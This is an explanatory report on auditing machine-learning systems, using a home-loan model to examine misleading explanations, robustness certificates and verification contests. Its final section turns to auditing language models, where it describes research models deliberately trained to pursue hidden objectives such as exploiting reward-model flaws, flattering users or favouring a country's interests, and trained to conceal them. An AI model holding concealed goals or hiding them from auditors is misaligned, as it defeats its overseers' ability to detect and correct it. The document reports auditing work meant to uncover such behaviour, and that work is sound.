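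Passing would not establish trust either, because the explanations could match the model closely within their regions and still mislead people. In the example of the income range and late payments, the rule might correctly predict the model's decision for nearly everyone in the region even if the model refused most of them because of where they lived.

The theorem also doesn't apply to an auditor with fuller access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard such an auditor as the only way forward, but leave open what access would be enough. Even black-box access lets the auditor invent applicants inside a region instead of waiting for real ones. Yadav and colleagues, whose query-saving method assumes an honest company, also considered a company that gives correct decisions but false explanations. In that case, the auditor can check an anchor by generating realistic applications within its range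 and measuring what share get the stated decision. By their formula, 738 applications are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

The auditor can check a counterfactual explanation in a similar way. One query shows whether the alternative application gets a different decision. To test the company's claim that it is the nearest such application, the auditor samples others that are closer to the original. The claim is false if any of them also reverses the decision, but it may be false even if none does, because the auditor can't try every possible application.

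But once auditors can submit their own applications, they may not need the company's explanations. By the same formula, estimating an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 queries. A 95% chance of catching a postcode effect that changes one decision in a hundred takes only the 299 random pairs from the previous section, or 598 queries. Yadav and colleagues conclude that if the company is likely to lie, it's better to audit without anchors than to verify them. Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly.

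This advice is less helpful when the law requires an explanation, as Regulation B does. An auditor who has to decide whether the bank gave applicants the true principal reasons for its decisions can't ignore the reasons it gave.

Access to a model's internal computations may help expose false evidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit 1,500 simple classifiers. Each network had to decide whether a reported response to a query was the classifier's real response. Access was decisive for this task, and the layers closest to the input helped most. For estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, more data and computing power mattered more than access. The experiment tested false responses rather than false explanations, and the classifiers were far simpler than a commercial credit model, so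 it supports Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's suggestion only indirectly.

All these checks also assume that the answers come from the model the bank actually uses. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes using cryptographic commitments to guarantee this.

### When an honest explanation reveals little

An auditor may learn almost nothing about a complicated model from an explanation, even a completely honest one. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume that before receiving the explanation, the auditor knows the general type of model and its decision for one applicant. Many possible models fit those facts. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of decisions about other applicants that those facts allowed.

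By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. For any list of other applicants and any outputs that such a tree could give them, some tree produces exactly those outputs and still gives the original applicant the same score and SHAP values. The auditor therefore can't use the original applicant's SHAP values to rule out anything about how the model treats the others. Similar results hold for anchors that are less than perfectly accurate and for ordinary counterfactual explanations. More explanations don't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

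An auditor can learn more from explanations if they know that the model is simple. For example, if the developer can show that its model is a single decision tree with at most six levels of questions, SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals all become informative. Günther and colleagues recommend that companies supplement explanations with facts about the model's complexity or robustness.

A counterfactual explanation is informative even for complicated models if it is guaranteed to be the nearest application with a different decision. Every application closer to the original must then get the original decision, which is the same kind of guarantee as a robustness certificate. But the software companies use generally searches for a nearby application without proving that it is the nearest.

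An explanation can count as "informative" because it rules out a few possibilities, yet be useless for deciding whether postcodes matter. The negative half of the result concerns conclusions that are certain, and Günther and colleagues leave open how much an auditor could learn by accepting probable ones. They also stress that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging.

### Doubts in Germany

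Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has warned against relying on explanations in official assessments. Its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, published on 6 January 2025, covers methods that explain a model's decisions after it has made them. The BSI considers these methods useful for research and for improving models in industry, but questions whether assessors and consumer-protection bodies can use them securely and reliably. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a summary from a German technology network, mentions two of the difficulties, which are that methods disagree with each other and that people can manipulate the explanations.

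The white paper isn't binding, but it could affect the rules. The BSI wrote it partly for experts on the committees working out how to implement the EU's AI Act. If those experts share the BSI's doubts, SHAP charts may do little to help a developer pass a conformity assessment.

Interviews with specialists support the same conclusion. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people who knew about both explanation methods and the certification of AI. The interviews took place by video between January and March 2024, and all the participants came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers let participants raise their own concerns, then grouped the answers by theme. They excluded two further interviews because those participants lacked expertise in one of the two subjects.

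Participants had successfully used explanations to find errors in models, check during development whether a model was behaving plausibly, and understand their data better. They were much more sceptical about using explanations to give assurances of safety. Almost all thought explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. They often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew of the criticisms and doubted its reliability.

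They disagreed about how much explanations should count in certification. Some expected explanations to play only a minor role, since certifiers can set performance thresholds instead. Others, especially those who had used explanations to catch problems early, wanted them included as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and mathematical verification.

Two participants said that, in their experience, certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. That can work for a machine part, because the manufacturer normally knows what it has built. But an AI developer, such as the bank's, could submit a wrong explanation in good faith because the explanation method was unreliable. Fresz and colleagues ask who would then be responsible. Developers can hardly guarantee that their explanations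 are correct, and certifiers would need considerable expertise to check them.

Another participant pointed out that traditional software testing assumes similar inputs behave alike, so one test can cover a whole class of cases. With machine learning, it is hard to say which cases belong in the same class. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor has a similar difficulty, because a decision about one applicant may reveal very little about similar applicants.

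The researchers found the study's fifteen participants through their own networks, so the sample can't represent the profession or show how common any of these views is. The study's findings on practice are more useful. If certifiers don't check whether evidence is correct, they are unlikely to notice a misleading explanation, regardless of what is possible in theory.

### Explanations can still help to find faults

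Explanations can still be useful to an auditor. *Position* (2024) distinguishes explanations that serve a model's users, such as doctors and patients, from those that help people question the model. It argues that the second kind can and should be used on any model, especially in high-stakes decisions. An explanation used this way can be incomplete or partly wrong, as long as it suggests something worth testing.

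The best quantitative evidence in favour comes from lending. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) modelled a lender and a regulator with different aims. The lender built a complex credit score from over 500 features, using credit bureau records of more than 200,000 borrowers. The regulator wanted similar approval rates across groups but could see only a simple summary of the score, based on a few key variables.

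| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Only a very simple model allowed | About 3.5 points |
| Complex model, with a summary of its average behaviour | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, with a summary aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting who would repay. The regulator therefore did better by allowing a complex model and asking the right question about it than by insisting on a model anyone could read. But the summaries in this study described the lender's score accurately and were designed around the regulator's concern. The result is good evidence for letting regulators decide what a company must explain, but much weaker evidence for accepting whatever explanation the company offers.

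Auditors can also give more weight to explanations that count against the developer. If the developer's report lists the postcode as a principal reason for some refusals, the auditor has good reason to take that seriously, because the developer had no incentive to invent it. A report that never mentions the postcode deserves less weight, because a dishonest developer with an unfair model could have written the same report as an honest one with a fair model.

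Suppose the developer supplies explanations for 2,000 refusals, and 40 of them list the postcode among the main reasons. The auditor could resubmit those 40 applications with other postcodes. If 25 are then approved, the auditor has found a fault using very few queries, and the evidence is the model's decisions rather than the developer's explanations of them. If none are approved, or if no explanation mentioned the postcode, the auditor would still have to test a random sample of refusals before reporting that the model met the limit.

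## How would an audit based on robustness tests and certificates work?

The regulator's other concern was that a trivial detail, such as a rounded salary, may have caused the applicant's refusal. The auditor would change details in her file and see whether the decision stays the same. The auditor would first write down exactly which changes must not alter the decision, then search for any that do, and then try to prove that there are no others.

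### Writing a claim that can be checked

The developer claimed that errors of up to 2% in recorded income change fewer than one decision in a thousand. Two auditors could test this claim and disagree. Suppose one applicant's decision changes only if the bank records her income as between 1.9% and 2% too low. An auditor who draws errors at random from the range of plus or minus 2% would land between those values one time in 40, and so would usually count her decision as stable. An auditor who checks whether any error within that range could change the decision would count it as unstable.

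A better claim settles this in advance:

| Part of the claim | Example for the home-loan model |
|---|---|
| System | The model version in use on 1 March, together with the bank's cut-off |
| Required behaviour | The same decision as with the correct figures |
| Kind and size of change | Any error of up to 2% in income, with every other field unchanged |
| Acceptance criterion | Fewer than 10 of last year's 10,000 decisions can change |

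Owotogbe and colleagues also want the auditor to list the assumptions behind a claim and justify anything it excludes. This claim excludes typing errors, such as a clerk adding an extra zero, so the auditor should explain why or write a second claim that covers them.

Programs that check neural networks need the same information in a stricter form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between such programs. Each problem consists of a network, a condition defining the permitted inputs, a condition on the outputs, and a time limit.

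The required behaviour can also be something other than an unchanged output. Some of the contest's problems require monotonicity, meaning that the output may move in only one direction as an input rises. A bank might require that a higher income never increases an applicant's predicted risk. If the auditor can prove this, they can check the 2% claim by testing only the lowest and highest permitted incomes.

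### What tests can rule out

The auditor may be able to test every allowed value of a single field. If the applicant earns $60,000 and the form records whole dollars, an error of up to 2% allows 2,401 different incomes. The auditor can submit them all with only black-box access, and if the model refuses every one, that proves the claim for this applicant.

This stops working when several fields can be wrong at once. Five fields with 2,401 possible values each have about 80 quadrillion combinations. The auditor could try 3,000 of them at random and, if none changed the decision, be 95% confident that fewer than about one combination in a thousand would. That is useful evidence about accidental errors if the random errors resemble the real ones, but much weaker evidence that a mortgage broker couldn't deliberately find a combination that changes the decision.

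To imitate the broker, testers use attacks, which are searches for the most damaging change. An attack on a neural network typically calculates which small change would move the score most, makes that change, and repeats until the decision flips or the search reaches the limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Researchers later used stronger attacks to break many defences that had withstood earlier ones.

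A certificate proves that no attack within the limit can succeed, but it is harder to obtain. In the 2026 contest, one entrant submitted a deliberately simple program that ran a standard attack followed by a basic proof method. It found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs. The gap in proofs is far larger than the gap in violations, although both are partly explained by the simple program handling fewer of the problem sets.

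Failures are also easier to verify than proofs. An auditor can check a claim that a certain change reverses a refusal by submitting the altered application. To accept a claim that no change reverses it, the auditor has to trust the program that produced the proof or repeat the work.

### Bound propagation on one neuron

The most successful programs in the contest base their proofs on bound propagation. They calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce for any permitted input, rather than running the network on one applicant.

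A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny credit model has a single neuron:

risk = ReLU(2 × debt − 3 × income + 1)

Debt and income are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.8. The applicant has a debt of 0.5 and an income of 0.2, so her risk is 1.4 and the bank refuses her. The auditor wants to know whether errors of up to 0.1 in each figure could have changed the decision.

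1. The permitted inputs are debts from 0.4 to 0.6 and incomes from 0.1 to 0.3.
2. The risk is lowest with the smallest debt and the largest income: 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 0.9.
3. It is highest with the largest debt and the smallest income: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9.
4. ReLU changes neither number, because both are positive.

Even the lowest possible risk is above 0.8, so no permitted error would have got her the loan. An error of size e in both fields can lower the risk by at most 5e, so the auditor can also guarantee the refusal for any error below 0.12. With errors of 0.15, the lowest risk would be 0.65, and the auditor would have a counterexample, because an applicant with a debt of 0.35 and an income of 0.35 gets the loan.

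In a larger network, the program passes these bounds from one layer to the next, and they can become too wide. Suppose two later neurons each copy the risk, and the final score is the first copy minus the second. The true score is always zero. But if the program uses only the bounds on each copy, 0.9 and 1.9, it calculates that the score lies between −1 and 1. If the bank's cut-off were 0.5, the program couldn't prove that the score stays below the cut-off, even though no input could raise it that high.

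Programs can deal with this by expressing each bound as a formula in terms of the earlier values, so that the two copies cancel, or by splitting the permitted inputs into smaller ranges and bounding each range separately. Splitting the range from 0.9 to 1.9 into ten equal parts would narrow the bounds on the score to −0.1 and 0.1, which is enough for a proof.

Splitting takes time because the program may have to consider both cases whenever a neuron's value before ReLU could be positive or negative. Twenty such neurons can produce over a million combinations. A program that keeps splitting can eventually settle many problems exactly, but one that stops early returns "unknown". An auditor should not count "unknown" as a pass or a failure.

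Bound propagation requires white-box access because it uses every weight in the model. The developer could run the program and report the results, but the auditor would then have to trust both the developer and the program.

### How large a network can be verified

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the values that neurons produce), and that even networks below that size needed special training that limited what they could learn. The field has advanced since then. In the main track of the 2026 contest, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

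Two of the problem sets, with 400 problems in total, used image classifiers with roughly 2.5 million to 3.8 million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers). The winner left 209 problems unsettled across the whole contest, so it must have settled at least 191 of those 400. The contest also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems concerned it, so the overall score doesn't show whether any program settled any of them.

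Besides size, architecture is an obstacle. Transformers, the basic design behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. The networks in the contest's dedicated set for vision transformers were therefore deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

The 94% also doesn't mean that a program could verify 94% of the models in use. Teams proposed the problems knowing what current programs can do, and some removed the easiest cases. One set of problems started from six image classifiers whose developers had trained them to be easier to verify. Even so, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran past the limit of 1,000 seconds. The most accurate of the six classified 85% of ordinary images correctly, but Ladner and colleagues report that it classified only 60% both correctly and with provable robustness.

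A neural network for home loans could be much smaller. One set of 1,080 problems in the contest used networks with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, a plausible size for a credit model. Each problem had a limit of 20 seconds, and by the same reasoning the winner must have settled at least 871 of them. At 20 seconds each, an auditor could check 400 refusals in just over two hours. If the bank used a single decision tree instead, the auditor could follow every branch that a permitted input could reach.

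The auditor should be careful about which program to trust. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One program did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, while the winner did so once. The true answer to many problems is unknown, so other mistakes may have gone unnoticed. To help catch such mistakes, one problem set contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks.

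Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the contest, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Good verification software may therefore become easy enough to build that auditors can check each result with two independent programs. It would be better still if the programs output proofs that others can check, which the contest's organisers eventually want.

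Rounding is another source of doubt, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while a deployed model rounds its calculations. If an applicant's score is extremely close to the cut-off, the bank's computer could produce a different decision from the one proven. The auditor can guard against this by requiring a small margin between the proven bound and the cut-off.

### Randomized smoothing

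Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size by treating the model as a black box. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. This creates a new, "smoothed" model, and Cohen and colleagues proved how far an input can move before the smoothed model's answer could change:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here R is the certified radius, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size. A lower bound on the probability that the original model gives the most common answer to a noisy copy is written as p. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

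Suppose the auditor sets σ at 0.5 and the model refuses all 1,000 noisy copies of the applicant's file. The true probability of refusal could still be slightly below 100%, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible model. The noisy copies form a cloud around the applicant, and the model refuses at least 99.3% of the cloud. In the worst case consistent with this, a straight boundary lies 2.46 standard deviations from the applicant, with approvals on the other side. If her file moves by less than that distance, more than half of the cloud stays on the refusal side, so the smoothed model still refuses her.

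The auditor needs to know the units to interpret the radius. Suppose one unit of income is $40,000. The certificate then covers any income error below about $49,000, if nothing else changes. If several fields change at once, the radius limits the straight-line distance, so four fields could each move by about 0.6 units. The postcode is a category, so adding this kind of noise to it makes no sense, and the auditor would have to hold it fixed.

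The radius grows slowly with more samples, and would rise only to about 1.91 if the model refused all of 100,000 noisy copies. It shrinks quickly when the model doesn't respond to every copy the same way. If the model refused 950 of 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.72.

Larger noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. In this example, the noise typically shifts income by $20,000, so the smoothed model can barely distinguish an applicant who earns $60,000 from one who earns $65,000. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. As they raised σ from 0.25 to 1, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed model was correct and certifiably robust within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images.

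An auditor could easily misuse such a certificate, because it applies to the smoothed model, not the original. If the bank makes its decisions by running the original model once, a radius of 1.23 guarantees nothing about those decisions. For the certificate to apply, the bank would have to use the smoothed model for real applicants, which means running the original many times for each decision. It would also need a rule for cases when the outputs for the noisy copies are too evenly divided to give a reliable answer. On ImageNet with σ at 0.25, this happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

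The guarantee is also statistical. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an auditor who issued 10,000 of them should expect as many as ten errors.

### Certificates for attributions

A bank that tells an applicant the three main reasons it refused her would want those reasons to stay the same if her income had been recorded slightly wrong. Smoothing can provide a certificate that they would.

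Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result, which Levine et al. and Salman et al. published in 2019. It applies to any function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. When the input moves by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of the function's average output over noisy copies of the input changes by at most d/σ.

To use this for attributions, the auditor makes noisy copies of the file, computes an attribution for each, and records which features are in the top three. The smoothed top three are the features that appear there most often. For each feature, the calculation returns 1 if the feature is in the top three and 0 if it isn't, so the average is the share of copies in which it appears. The smoothed top three can't change within a radius of

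R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)]

where a is a lower bound on that share for the weakest of the three features, and b is an upper bound for the strongest feature outside them. Suppose σ is 0.5, late payments are the weakest of the top three with a share of at least 84%, and the postcode is the strongest outsider with at most 16%. Then Φ⁻¹ gives about 1 and −1, and the radius is 0.5. If one unit of income is $40,000, no income error below about $20,000 could bring the postcode into the smoothed top three.

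The division by two is needed because a change in the file could lower the share for late payments and raise the share for the postcode at the same time. If the two features had nearly equal shares, the radius would be close to zero, and the bank would do better to report them as a tie.

This can require a lot of computation. With sampled SHAP at 500 model runs per attribution, 1,000 noisy copies would take 500,000 runs for a single applicant. The certificate also covers only the smoothed reasons, so the bank would have to send those to the applicant instead of the ordinary SHAP results.

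A certificate of stability doesn't show that the attributions are faithful, so the auditor should check faithfulness first and then ask for certificates only if the reasons need to withstand small changes to the input. If a corrected income turns a refusal into an approval, the old reasons no longer apply, so a useful certificate would cover only changes that leave the decision as it was.

### When the limit misses the real hazard

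Critics of certificates object that mathematicians choose limits that make proofs easier, while real errors take other forms. A bank clerk who types $45,000 instead of $54,000 makes a 17% error, far outside a 2% limit. If the credit bureau's feed fails and sends a blank, no limit on the size of numerical errors covers the missing value. In images, a certificate with a radius of 1 covers a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels, but fog can change every pixel by more than that.

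The auditor could choose the limit from evidence about the hazard, for example by using the bank's records to set the limit for income. Each field could have its own limit, with a wide one for savings that applicants report themselves and a narrow one for salaries that an outside service confirms. Bound propagation handles such limits easily. Randomized smoothing originally certified the same distance in every direction, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that certify regions of other shapes.

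Another reply is to describe the hazard itself mathematically. The 2026 contest included several attempts:

- For slanted handwriting, researchers attached a second network that generates slanted versions of a digit, and asked whether the classifier reads all of them correctly.
- For reworded sentences, they generated many rewordings, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The classifier had to give the right answer everywhere in the box.
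- For a robot whose camera moves, they calculated how each pixel could change as the camera shifted or turned.

These limits are closer to real hazards, but each depends on how the hazard is modelled. The box may exclude rewordings that nobody generated and include points that match no sentence. The camera example covers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a working robot would experience, so it shows that the method is possible but not that the robot would be safe to work beside.

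The objection is therefore strong for cameras and language, but weaker for loan applications, where many errors are small changes to a few numbers. Even for loans, the auditor needs tests as well as certificates. Swapped digits and missing data produce few enough cases that the auditor can try them all. But a recession changes whether people with the same application repay their loans, so the auditor needs new repayment data to measure how well the model performs in one.

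### From individual proofs to an audit finding

The auditor's choice of method depends partly on access:

| Method | Access | What a good result shows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Black-box | Harmful changes are rare among those sampled | Can miss deliberate manipulation |
| Attack | Usually white-box | This attack found no harmful change | A stronger attack might |
| Bound propagation | White-box | No permitted change alters the decision | May return "unknown" |
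| Randomized smoothing | Black-box | The same, with a stated confidence | Covers only the smoothed model |

Suppose the developer lets the auditor run a verification program on all 10,000 of last year's decisions. The program proves that 9,950 can't change within the 2% limit, finds counterexamples for 4, and returns "unknown" for 46. Between 4 and 50 decisions are therefore unstable. The criterion was fewer than 10, so the auditor can't yet say whether the model meets it.

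The auditor could give the program more time to check the 46 unknown cases. If it then proved that 43 of them were stable, between 4 and 7 decisions would be unstable, and the model would meet the criterion. If it instead found six more counterexamples, the number of unstable decisions would reach 10, and the model would fail regardless of the remaining cases. A report that gave only the share of proven decisions, 99.5%, would not show this difference.

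Even if the model passes, the bank could ask a loan officer to review the four counterexamples, because they are real applications that a small income error could have decided. If the program has proved the applicant's refusal stable, the regulator can rule out the rounded salary as the cause.

### Standards and requirements for the audit

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards, which covers the robustness of neural networks, offers some guidance on organising this work. Its first part, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), gives an overview of the available methods and a typical workflow. According to a summary by the testing company Nemko, the workflow begins with setting measurable robustness goals, followed by planning tests that combine statistical, empirical and formal methods (mathematical proofs, such as those from bound propagation).

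The second part, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full standard, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. A third part will do the same for statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of it dated December 2025, and ISO/IEC lists the vote as closed.

The stated subject of all three is methodology. An auditor can use them to justify choosing a proof over a random test, but has to get the 2% limit and the acceptable number of unstable decisions from another source, as with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act.

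Owotogbe and colleagues looked at the audit as a whole. They selected 74 papers from 2,890 search results, drew 43 requirements from them, and put these to 128 practitioners. The later requirement on external components brought the total to 44.

Several of the requirements would affect the home-loan audit. One is to investigate whether a failure began in the model or elsewhere in the system, such as in the salary-checking service. Others are to keep logs that allow someone to reconstruct a failure, and to repeat the assessment when the data, model or conditions of use change. If the auditor runs out of time or computing power, the conclusion should cover only what the auditor assessed.

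The practitioners agreed with most of this. Of their 5,504 ratings, 81% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Support ranged from 72%, for deciding which stakeholders to involve according to their exposure to risk, to 88%, for making robustness tools compatible with a company's existing systems. In their comments, some practitioners warned against burdening low-risk systems and against confusing the auditor's job with the engineer's. For example, an auditor should check whether a fix works rather than give credit for having one.

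This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because it is easy to agree that an audit should check its data or document its conclusions. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year of experience in assessing robustness, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only a third had ever worked on an AI robustness audit or assessment. The literature search also only covered papers that mentioned practitioners and interviews or surveys, so it probably missed much of the mathematical work on certificates.

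More importantly, nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues did not test whether following them helps auditors find more failures, or whether two auditors who follow them would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The practitioners never rated the 44th requirement, because it was added after they filled in the survey. For now, the list is most useful for checking an audit plan for omissions.

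### What was auditable in 2022, and what has changed

The German white paper *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough picture of how mature these methods were a few years earlier. It summarises a workshop that the BSI held jointly with Germany's association of technical inspection bodies and a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin in October 2021. It proposes a "Certification Readiness Matrix", a table whose rows are the stages of an AI system's life and whose columns are the properties an auditor might assess. Each cell is scored from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (a full audit is possible).

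Traceability and risk management scored highest, followed by some aspects of performance, because auditors could adapt methods they already used for other products. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most further work. Berghoff and colleagues thought that breakthroughs allowing a full audit of these properties were unlikely in the near future.

They also stressed that the scores were rough estimates based on their own experience and intuition. Each cell showed the best score from any of the workshop's ten talks, so a typical auditor would have been able to do less than the matrix showed.

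Robustness has probably advanced the most since then, at least for small networks with numerical inputs. Auditors now have an international standard for formal methods, which didn't exist in 2022. They can also choose among programs that read the same file formats, and public results show which of those programs make mistakes. An auditor could realistically ask for proofs about a small credit model today.

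Progress on interpretability is harder to see. In January 2025, the BSI still doubted whether assessors could rely on explanations that a company produces after a model's decision. Berghoff and colleagues had expected auditors to need methods for all the technical properties within two to three years, when the AI Act was due to apply. The EU has since postponed most of those duties to December 2027 or later.

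## Do these measurements work on large language models?

The home-loan model turns a fixed form into one score, so an auditor can divide the score among the form's entries or prove that it stays on one side of the cut-off. Suppose the bank also adds a website assistant built on another company's proprietary large language model. The assistant answers applicants' questions in free text, requests documents and passes files to a loan officer. The regulator again wants to know whether the system treats people differently because of where they live, and whether trivial details change what it does.

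### What changes when the output is text or actions

Attribution needs a list of features. A loan form provides one because every applicant fills in the same fields. When applicants write to an assistant instead, one might state her neighbourhood, another might reveal it by naming her children's school, and a third might never mention it. The auditor could treat each word as a feature, but then two prompts rarely have the same features, and the neighbourhood's influence may be spread over several words.

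It is also harder to say which outputs are correct. The assistant could explain a refusal in thousands of acceptable ways. The auditor has to define what counts as a failure, such as giving a false reason, and someone has to check every answer against that definition. Researchers often give this job to a second language model, whose mistakes affect the measurement.

Measuring robustness requires a limit on how much the input changes. For income, that limit could be 2%, but sentences have no obvious equivalent. Adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A realistic audit would therefore report how often the assistant fails, rather than whether its output stays the same.

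Each action the assistant takes affects what it has to deal with next. If it requests the wrong document at the second step, the remaining steps start from a situation the auditor may never have tested.

### Scoring the words of a prompt

An auditor can still use the attribution methods for credit scores after choosing a number for them to explain. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, based on the prompt x and the words it has already produced. The logarithm of the probability of a whole answer y is the sum over its words:

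log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Shapley values or integrated gradients can divide this number among the words of the prompt. But the attributions apply only to one exact wording of the answer, and another wording with the same meaning could get different ones. Deleting words to measure their effect can also leave a prompt that no applicant would write.

Editing the prompt and counting the results is more direct. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how much more or less often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a model kept making the same coding error, apparently because some parameter names had misled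 it, and the investigator tested that explanation by renaming them.

The bank's auditor could do the same with black-box access. Suppose the assistant tells an applicant to expect a refusal in 24 of 30 responses when she mentions her neighbourhood, and in 9 of 30 when the auditor substitutes another neighbourhood. This difference would be good evidence that the neighbourhood affects the answer to this prompt. It wouldn't show how many other applicants are affected. To estimate that, the auditor would have to repeat the experiment on a random sample of conversations.

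### Tracing an answer to internal features

An auditor with white-box access can look inside the model for causes of its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable topics. An attribution graph estimates how these features influenced each other and the output. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

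These tools can give an auditor useful leads. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in language models and had an AI agent search for them. One model was biased against AI regulation, and an agent that could only chat with it found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16. In another case, the agent saw directly relevant features about programming problems, but it asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

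It's harder to show that these tools can identify causes. Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents could use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a third, similar tool, while others saw only the transcript. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

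Most of the behaviours in this experiment were simple, and the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones. The researchers could also find the right answer by running the edited prompt, whereas developers often use these tools when they have no such check. But an attribution is a claim about what contributed to an output, and the tools failed to support claims of that kind in this experiment.

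### Tracing an answer to training data

If the bank's assistant keeps giving a false reason for refusals, it may have learned this from particular training documents. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if the developer had given a training document more or less weight. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that in larger models, the influential documents tended to share the output's themes rather than its words.

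A simpler approach is to search the training data for passages similar in meaning to the model's answer. A match gives the auditor something to test, but it doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Both approaches require the training data, which developers of proprietary models rarely share.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known test of these tools is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The researchers taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them, so that its hidden objective was to produce whatever a reward model would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

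Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. This suggests that access matters, but one failure could also reflect that team's skill or luck.

Researchers can't easily repeat such a game with people, because they would already know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents. A single agent found the objective only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. To counter this, they ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. One agent guessed from the model's internal features that it recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed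 this by chatting with it. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to the agents' success. But the researchers developed the agents on the same game they tested them on, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

AuditBench tests whether these results hold more widely. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models in four ways and made them unlikely to admit the behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

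| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as if it were the user | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue | Black-box | 51.6% |
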